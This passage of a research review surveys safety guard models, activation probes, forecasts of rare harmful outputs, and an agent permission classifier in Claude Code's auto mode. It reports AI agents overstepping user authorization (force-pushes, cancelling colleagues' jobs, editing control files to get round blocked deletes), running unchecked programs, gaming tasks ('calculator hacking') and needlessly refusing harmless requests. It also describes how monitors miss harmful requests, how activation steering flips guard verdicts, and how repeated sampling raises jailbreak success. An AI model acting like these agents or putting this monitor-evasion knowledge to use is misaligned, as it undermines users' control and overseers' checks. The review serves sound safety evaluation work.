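Lenin and colleagues also compiled published scores for about 20 guard models. Every model with scores for both prompts and responses had a higher average F1 on prompts. The table shows five of these models on the three benchmarks that label both prompts and responses.

| Guard model (F1 on prompts / on answers) | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average, all benchmarks |
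|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.2 / 83.3 | 70.6 / 63.7 | 73.0 / 66.4 | 75.9 / 68.9 |
| WildGuard | 98.9 / 86.3 | 80.7 / 83.2 | 88.9 / 75.4 | 85.8 / 81.4 |
| NemoGuard | 75.2 / 81.4 | 86.8 / 87.6 | 81.6 / 77.5 | 82.9 / 78.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 98.7 / 71.1 | 86.3 / 81.9 | 88.1 / 77.9 | 87.0 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 100 / 87.2 | 86.1 / 86.1 | 88.9 / 78.9 | 86.2 / 83.6 |

The prompt and response tasks have separate truth labels, so the higher prompt scores don't mean that prompts predict harmful answers better than the answers themselves do. Some prompt tests are also very easy. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. On Aegis 2.0, the difference in scores between the two tasks mostly disappears or reverses.

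Guards score lower on more natural prompts. The test prompts in ToxicChat come from real users of a public chatbot, and about 7% are toxic. The five guards in the table score between 51.3 and 75.6 on ToxicChat, compared with at least 98 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of unambiguous test prompts.

Averages can also hide missed cases. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 caught about 63% of harmful requests but only about 53% of harmful answers. Some public rankings don't test answers at all, so they are little help to a company choosing an output filter. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran guard models on 7,232 prompts and left the space for the answer empty.

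Labeling prompts may not require a specialist guard. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asked eight general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful. Their average F1 scores across five datasets ranged from 82.9 to 86.7, similar to those of the better guards in the table, although the mix of datasets was different.

Guards often do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. All ten guards Young tested were less accurate on the new prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate overall, was right on 91% of the public prompts but about a third of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some guards' training data included the public test prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since many disguise a harmful request as business or research. A set of 145 prompts is too small to rank the guards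 reliably.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a ProtectAI detector had an F1 of 1 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and an F1 of 0 on 200 examples it had not seen. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorization. Another likely cause is that the detector is meant to detect prompt injections, while the unseen test consisted largely of plainly worded requests, half of them harmful.

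Response classifiers can also perform poorly on unfamiliar data. On the prompts and answers that Mishra and colleagues collected, Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.25 before fine-tuning and 0.89 afterward. Error rates can also vary by language. Astroware's multilingual guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. These results are a reason to test any guard, whether it checks prompts or responses, on a company's own traffic before relying on published scores.

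### Many answers to one prompt

Mishra and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each prompt. Larsen studied how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Four models answered 876 harmful requests 20 times each, under different random seeds and temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests.

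Most requests got the same verdict all 20 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. A score assigned before the model answers could be accurate on these requests, because the usual result depends mainly on the prompt and the model. Unstable verdicts were concentrated in areas where the rules are unclear. Nearly 90% of requests about copyrighted material had them, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

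Some of the apparent instability came from the measurement. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how graphics chips round numbers and to inconsistency in the judge.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.6% with one answer per request to 74% with 10,000. This is compatible with Larsen's results, because a request with a one-in-5,000 chance of a harmful answer on each try would almost always get 20 safe answers in a row, but would have about an 86% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

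Large samples also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. The 74% figure could therefore be somewhat too high. With 100 answers per request, manual inspection in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found at least one success for about 42% of the 50 requests.

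*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase in observed success came when the number of samples rose from small to moderate, so an attacker may not need thousands of attempts.

Some prompt labels that look like false alarms in the data from Mishra and colleagues would therefore probably prove correct if the user kept trying. A response classifier could still stop the harmful answer, but it would have to succeed on every attempt.

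### Needless refusals

A prompt check can also flag harmless requests because they contain alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged more of the prompts as the number of such words rose, while the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, interprets needless refusals as a sign that models memorize familiar patterns of risk without learning to reason about context. Guards that read the answer can make the same mistake. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard had flagged safe answers for phrases such as "kill the lights."

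*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in longer conversations. A simulated user pursued one of 132 malicious or 146 harmless goals over several turns. A guard model, which could read the earlier conversation, checked either each new request or each request with its answer. A flag added a warning to the chatbot's instructions instead of blocking anything. The table shows the share of malicious conversations that produced harm, followed by the share of harmless ones with a needless refusal, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as the guard model.

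| Chatbot (harm / needless refusals) | No guard | Guard reads the request | Guard reads the request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% / 9% | 30% / 55% | 37% / 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% / 21% | 14% / 62% | 20% / 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14% / 12% | 6% / 53% | 11% / 17% |

The early check prevented more harm with all three chatbots, but it also caused many more needless refusals. It intervened more often, on 76% of turns in malicious conversations with the Llama model, compared with 54% for the later check. Its advantage may therefore reflect a looser cutoff rather than better judgment, and a later check that flagged more might have prevented as much harm. Llama Guard 3, by contrast, prevented slightly more harm when it also read the answer. Guo and colleagues used WildGuard to decide which conversations were harmful, so the results also depend on that model's errors.

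### Training on the safety of the answer

Analyzing the prompt more carefully can't fully solve the problem of dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. A chemistry teacher and a would-be poisoner might type the same question. Whoever asks, a general explanation could be safe while a detailed procedure could be dangerous.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company's o3 model behaved after training that focused on the request. The researchers asked o3 how to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise but refused when it sounded more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

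Their alternative trains a model to be as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. The model first learns from examples to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Two other models rate each answer, one for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

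r = h × s

For example, a detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 scores 0.1, and a useful overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.6. If the detailed answer were only a borderline violation, with s = 0.5, it would score 0.45, less than the overview. The model can get a high h by suggesting a safe alternative when it can't do what the user asked.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

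GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the new training.

Comparing the two matched versions on the biological prompts is more informative. On those prompts, the new training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

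Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy judged how two matched versions of a model, one with the new training and one with the old, answered 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and the rest were ties. This supports the automated results, though OpenAI ran both evaluations on its own models.

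The experiments show that a verdict on the answer can be a better training target than a verdict on the request. They don't test whether a filter should run before or after the answer, because a model trained this way adjusts what it writes without a separate check. The request still matters, since both rating models receive it along with the answer, and under OpenAI's policy the model should refuse when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative method, which keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing but makes refusals more constructive.

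## Forecasts from the model's own signals

The benchmark from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues showed that the same prompt can get a safe answer from one model and a harmful one from another. A forecast based on the answering model's internal state can also differ between models for the same prompt.

### Why the internal state may predict the answer

Before a language model produces its first token, it passes the whole prompt through a stack of layers. For every token in the prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called activations. The model calculates the probabilities of its first token from the last layer's activations for the prompt's last token, so those activations help determine whether the answer opens with an apology or a list of steps.

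The prompt and the model's weights fully determine the activations, so in principle the activations add no information for someone who has both. They do save computation, because a probe uses calculations the larger model has already made, while a small prompt classifier would have to imitate that model to work out how it will respond.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could predict general features of a whole response from the model's activations on the prompt, including the response's length and the answer to a multiple-choice question. Exact wording is much harder to predict. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Whether the model will refuse or comply is a general feature of the response, so it is a more promising target than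 exact wording.

Models also seem to use partly separate mechanisms to recognize harmful requests and to produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of several models' parameters. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks but could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. A probe could therefore detect that a request is harmful without detecting that the model is about to comply.

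### How a linear probe works

To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on a set of prompts and record its activations at a fixed position, such as the last token of each prompt. They label each example as harmful or harmless. For a new prompt with activations h₁ to h_d, the probe calculates a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

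Suppose there were only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.9, −0.4 and 1.2 and a constant b of −1.5. The sum is 1.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.3, which gives a probability of about 79%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probability is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. The language model doesn't change, and the probe adds only one multiplication per activation.

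The probe forecasts a model's behavior if it is trained on labels that describe the answers that model went on to give. If the labels describe the requests instead, it is a prompt classifier that takes the model's internal signals as input.

### ForeSight

Wang and colleagues' *ForeSight* reads a model's activations just after its first token and uses labels on the answers. It is more elaborate than a linear probe. It trains a linear classifier on each layer, keeps the activations with the largest weights, and averages those that rise and fall together. A small neural network then turns the several hundred resulting numbers into a probability.

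The table compares its F1 scores (0 to 100) with those of the best of six text classifiers on each benchmark. The text classifiers received the first ten tokens of the answer.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: ForeSight | Llama 3.1 8B: best text classifier | Qwen3 8B: ForeSight | Qwen3 8B: best text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 70.0 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.2 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
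| CatQA | 63.7 | 55.9 | 74.5 | 49.4 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 74.1 | 81.5 | 55.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 69.1 |

ForeSight won every comparison in the table, but the comparisons were uneven because five of the six text classifiers had no training on this task. The classifiers may also not have received the user's request. According to the paper's description they did, but the instructions it reproduces for them describe an input with only the opening of the answer. If those instructions are accurate, the classifiers had to make their predictions from a few words such as "Here are some steps you can."

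The Qwen scores are also based on very few harmful answers. The three judge models agreed that an answer was harmful only nine times each on HarmEval and CatQA, and most of those examples went into training. The published figures imply that the HarmEval test set contained 94 answers, of which one was harmful. ForeSight flagged that answer and one harmless one. The F1 of 83.1 appears to be the average of the F1 for harmful answers (66.7) and for harmless ones (99.5). A classifier that never flagged anything would score almost 50 on that measure.

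Requiring all three judges to agree removed about 24% of the Llama answers and 13% of the Qwen answers. ForeSight's scores correlated only modestly with the number of judges that rated an answer harmful (an average rank correlation of 0.34), so ForeSight would probably be less accurate on the disputed answers.

Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 dropped from 73 to 52 for Llama and from 77 to 63 for Qwen. Flipping a coin would score about 48 on the Llama answers. Competing methods that used activations or word probabilities did even worse in these tests.

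A forecast that uses the first-token state is, strictly speaking, made after the output has begun. The system has already made its first random choice, and an answer that starts with "Sure" is more likely to comply than one that starts with "Sorry." A classifier trained on the first-token state was less accurate when Wang and colleagues applied it to the state at the end of the prompt, though it had not been trained on that state. The difference hardly matters to the user, because an operator can hold back one token until the score is ready.

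The operator could also sample a different first token. Wang and colleagues tried this on 25 requests that had led to harmful answers. ForeSight found a low-risk first token for 21 of them, and 17 of the new answers were safe. Some of those 17 requests would probably have received a safe answer on any second attempt, since a model's answers vary.

### Signals available before the first token

Other methods use only the model's activations on the prompt, before it generates any output. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on these activations to predict whether a model would refuse a request or comply with a jailbreak. The probes also worked on new datasets, but the model's behavior was harder to predict when outputs were longer.

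*Prefix Probing*, from Yang and colleagues, needs no access to activations. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible opening words. Beforehand, a search program finds some openings that are likelier after harmless prompts, typically agreement, and others that are likelier after harmful prompts, typically refusal. For each new prompt x, the score is

s(x) = average log-probability of the refusing openings − average log-probability of the agreeing openings

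If the refusing openings average −0.5 per token and the agreeing ones −2.0, the score is 1.5. The method flags prompts that score above a chosen cutoff. Since the model has already processed the prompt, the check adds only 3 to 15 milliseconds.

Across eight models, its average F1 ranged from 79 to 86, close to what the same models achieved when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Performance depended heavily on the choice of openings. For Qwen3 8B, hand-written openings gave an AUROC of 0.30, worse than guessing, while openings found by search gave 0.84. Openings chosen for conversational models also worked poorly on models that reason before answering, and vice versa.

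These scores measure agreement with labels on the prompt. A high score means that the model is likely to refuse, so a harmful answer is less likely. The most dangerous requests are those the model is about to comply with, and a jailbreak that makes compliance more likely also lowers the score.

Probes trained on prompt labels can have a similar weakness, as the title of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) suggests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 models, using requests reworded with persuasive arguments or jailbreak techniques. At the same false positive rate, these methods detected harmful requests no better than the model's own refusals did. A monitor adds protection only if it catches harmful requests that the model would otherwise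 answer, so overall accuracy on prompts can greatly overstate its value.

### Harmful meaning or surface wording

Probes often get excellent scores on data that resembles their training set. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three benchmarks, but it used a single Llama model and did not test against attackers. Such scores don't show whether a probe has learned what makes a request harmful or only how the harmful examples were worded.

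Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to separate the two. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, but far less accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 99.4% on the familiar data to 0.5% on HarmBench, so it missed nearly every harmful request there. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data, which suggests that the probes could do well on that data without capturing what the requests meant.

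The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share rose to between 83% and 100%. Single words also caused false alarms, which occurred on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

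These experiments are strong evidence against the probes they tested, but weaker evidence about what the activations contain. The harmless training prompts came from general instruction datasets and differed from the harmful ones in style as well as content. A probe could separate the two by style alone, so training did little to favor a subtler signal. Training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording would remove that shortcut.

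Changing how researchers collect the activations may also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes that read the activations after a short instruction, which is appended to the user's prompt and removed before the model answers. Earlier work found that describing the classification task in this way improved monitoring on unfamiliar data.

A specialized guard model can be sensitive to wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured how Qwen3Guard's activations changed as requests became more explicit, then added that change to its activations for vaguely worded requests. This flipped most of the guard's verdicts, although the text was the same. A change measured using only harmless prompts worked as well. The experiment covered only one guard and one kind of intervention.

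### Predicting an answer from the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, which gives a forecaster more material, but unsafe reasoning does not always lead to an unsafe answer. *SafeChain* (2025) graded both the reasoning and the final answers in responses to one set of harmful prompts. In 22.4% of cases the reasoning was unsafe but the answer was safe, and in 34.8% both were unsafe. If a monitor had treated all unsafe reasoning as a warning of an unsafe answer, about two in five of its warnings would have been wrong.

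Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared forecasts based on the text of a model's reasoning with forecasts from a linear probe on its activations during that reasoning. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models that had lost some of their safety training during later training on math and science. Each forecaster used the request and the complete reasoning to predict whether the answer would be safe.

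For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1, the probe's F1 was 69 to 74 on three benchmarks. The best text-based monitor scored 52 on two of them and 65 on the third. On two other models, the probe also had the highest F1 at a single cutoff, but a text classifier had a slightly higher AUPRC.

Seven graduate students also made predictions for 60 examples. Both they and GPT-4.1 did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. Students who had studied those 100 examples did worse than students who had not, apparently because they relied on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. In the comparisons Meehl studied, the formula and the expert had the same facts, but here the probe used activations, which the students couldn't see. The monitors that had the same text as the students are a fairer test of method, and GPT-4.1 also performed poorly.

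The probe could also make forecasts before the reasoning was finished. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judged that a reliable forecast needed about half of the reasoning.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that in four open reasoning models, a probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token's text was almost useless for predicting refusal. When they trained probes at different points in the prompt, the predictions were weak until near the end and then improved sharply, so much of the signal was available before the model had written anything.

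They also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model produce eight final answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The reasoning text sometimes switched between favoring refusal and favoring compliance, but about three-quarters of these switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

The two studies are compatible, because an outcome can be settled before a probe can identify it reliably. They also used different models and labels. Ri and colleagues predicted refusal, including refusals of harmless requests, so their probe does not directly forecast harm. At a chosen cutoff, it was right about 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, so it would still make many mistakes in live traffic.

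### Estimating how often a prompt fails

An operator can estimate a prompt's danger without interpreting activations by running the prompt many times and counting the harmful answers. Twenty harmful answers in 1,000 runs give an estimated rate of 2%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the underlying rate the prompt's elicitation probability. The estimate is available before the next run, but it depends on judging earlier outputs and is too slow to calculate for every incoming request.

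Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful one. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then gives each harmful answer less weight to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, innocent rewording could change a prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may not hold for a close paraphrase.

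### From small tests to rare failures

Jones and colleagues used elicitation probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would miss. A test of 1,000 prompts can't include the riskiest prompt in 100,000, but it can show how quickly risk rises toward the top of the range. Their method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often forms a straight line when plotted against that score. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

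In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend holds, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then produce the harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

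Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave accurate forecasts.

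The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how a forecast can fail even when this is true. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest, a small test may miss it, and the line then describes only the common kinds. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

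These forecasts concern the worst prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how common bad behavior would be overall. They removed the old model's last reply from real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one, and used another model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, they graded real traffic in the same way.

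Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest miss was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast from the replay was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live service, such as tools that behaved differently, and much less to changes in what users asked.

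## Checking an agent's planned action before it runs

A check on an agent's planned action has more evidence than a prompt classifier or a forecast from activations, but it is still uncertain what the action will do and whether the user wanted it. A missed danger can also be harder to fix, because some actions are irreversible.

### What a later check can undo

If an agent edits a file under version control, which keeps earlier versions, a person can look at the edit an hour later and restore the old text. Waiting does little harm, and the reviewer can run the program to see whether the edit works. But if an agent posts a password to a public website, someone may use it before the owner changes it. Recovering a deleted branch depends on whether a colleague has a copy.

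Suppose a check before execution stops 80% of dangerous actions, while a review afterward detects 99% of them but can undo only half the damage. The check prevents 80% of the harm and the review about 50%. The review would prevent more harm than the check only if it could undo more than about 81% of the damage. Using both would prevent about 90%.

Agents sometimes run a program before they have finished inspecting it. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test that takes place in shared professional workspaces, describes a task in which the user told Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared program. The agent issued the commands to run the program and to take it apart for inspection at the same time, so its warning came after the program had run. In another case, GPT-6 Astra tried to read a prepared program, failed, and ran it anyway.

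### How auto mode works

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. By November 2026, this was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files, edit files inside the project folder, and take actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would exempt the commands that could do the most damage from review. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

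In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the exact commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user had approved it. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, because that output can include a web page or file with hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate probe scans the output and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

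When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the command output, the classifier did worse on a collection of real actions that had overstepped the user's request, though an ideal judge in Blackwell's sense would never do worse with extra evidence. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

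The check has two stages. First, the classifier gives a one-token answer, with instructions to err toward blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before it decides. It is instructed to judge a command's real effect, including the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier, and to treat an action as unauthorized unless the user has approved it. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" has not given permission.

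After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user for input. If no user is available, the session ends. An agent stopped by a false alarm can therefore usually continue the task after one extra attempt.

### Error rates on real and synthetic actions

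Anthropic's March 2026 results cover 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about 930 of the 1,000 dangerous actions in every million and block about 85,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 1%. The full check would catch about 830 and block about 4,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 17%.

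At a precision of 17%, about five in six alarms are false, and a person who had to investigate every alarm would soon tire of them. This precision is more tolerable here because the agent responds to most alarms by trying something else. By the formula used earlier to weigh the two kinds of error, blocking at this precision is worthwhile if a missed danger is at least five times as bad as a needless block.

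The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. These cases may also be more conspicuous than oversteps that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous operation but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Because consent depends on what the user meant, seeing the force-push run wouldn't show whether the user had agreed to it. Asking the user would, and it is most useful to ask before any history is overwritten.

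### Human reviewers and approval fatigue

Asking users to approve every action can cause approval fatigue, where they approve requests without reading them closely. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let shell commands run without a prompt, most of them broad enough to allow almost any code.

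To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published some of the counts in this table, and the rest can be calculated from them.

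| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either flagged would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, so adding these testers to the classifier would have caught almost no more.

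Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue within the session can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

Anthropic ran the trial on its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer protecting a live database might review commands more carefully than they did. The trial measured habitual clicking, which may be how most people use these prompts, but it can't show how the classifier compares with careful review. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully examines every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial also counted only the dangerous commands each side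 caught, not the harmless ones each would have blocked.

The result fits the older finding that fixed procedures usually do at least as well as people. It is not evidence that an early check beats a later one, because both sides judged the command before it ran.

A second comparison used the severity grades for real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a severe harmful action (7 or more out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The difference held at every severity level.

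This comparison comes closer to measuring real damage, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the pipeline flagged harmless auto mode sessions at a higher rate than harmless manual ones, auto mode would look safer than it was.

Outside firms tested auto mode, including Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

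A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so the test could not show much benefit from auto mode.

### An independent test with 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reported a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. They wrote 128 maintenance requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request authorized some targets but not similar ones nearby. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs had almost the same name.

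The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorized.

| | Unauthorized changes missed | Authorized changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits exempt from the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

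Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from the exempt edits. The test environment stored its lists of jobs and files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the list directly, and auto mode allowed the edit. Reviewing an edit later is less of a safeguard when the file controls a live system and the change takes effect immediately.

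The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidental oversteps in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier would often need the output of an earlier command to tell, for example, a user's job from a colleague's, and auto mode withholds that output. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable and that the difference doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure.

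The test also shows the effect of the base rate. More than half of the attempted changes were unauthorized, so 55% of the classifier's blocks were correct. That is higher than the 17% precision calculated above, even though the error rates were much worse.

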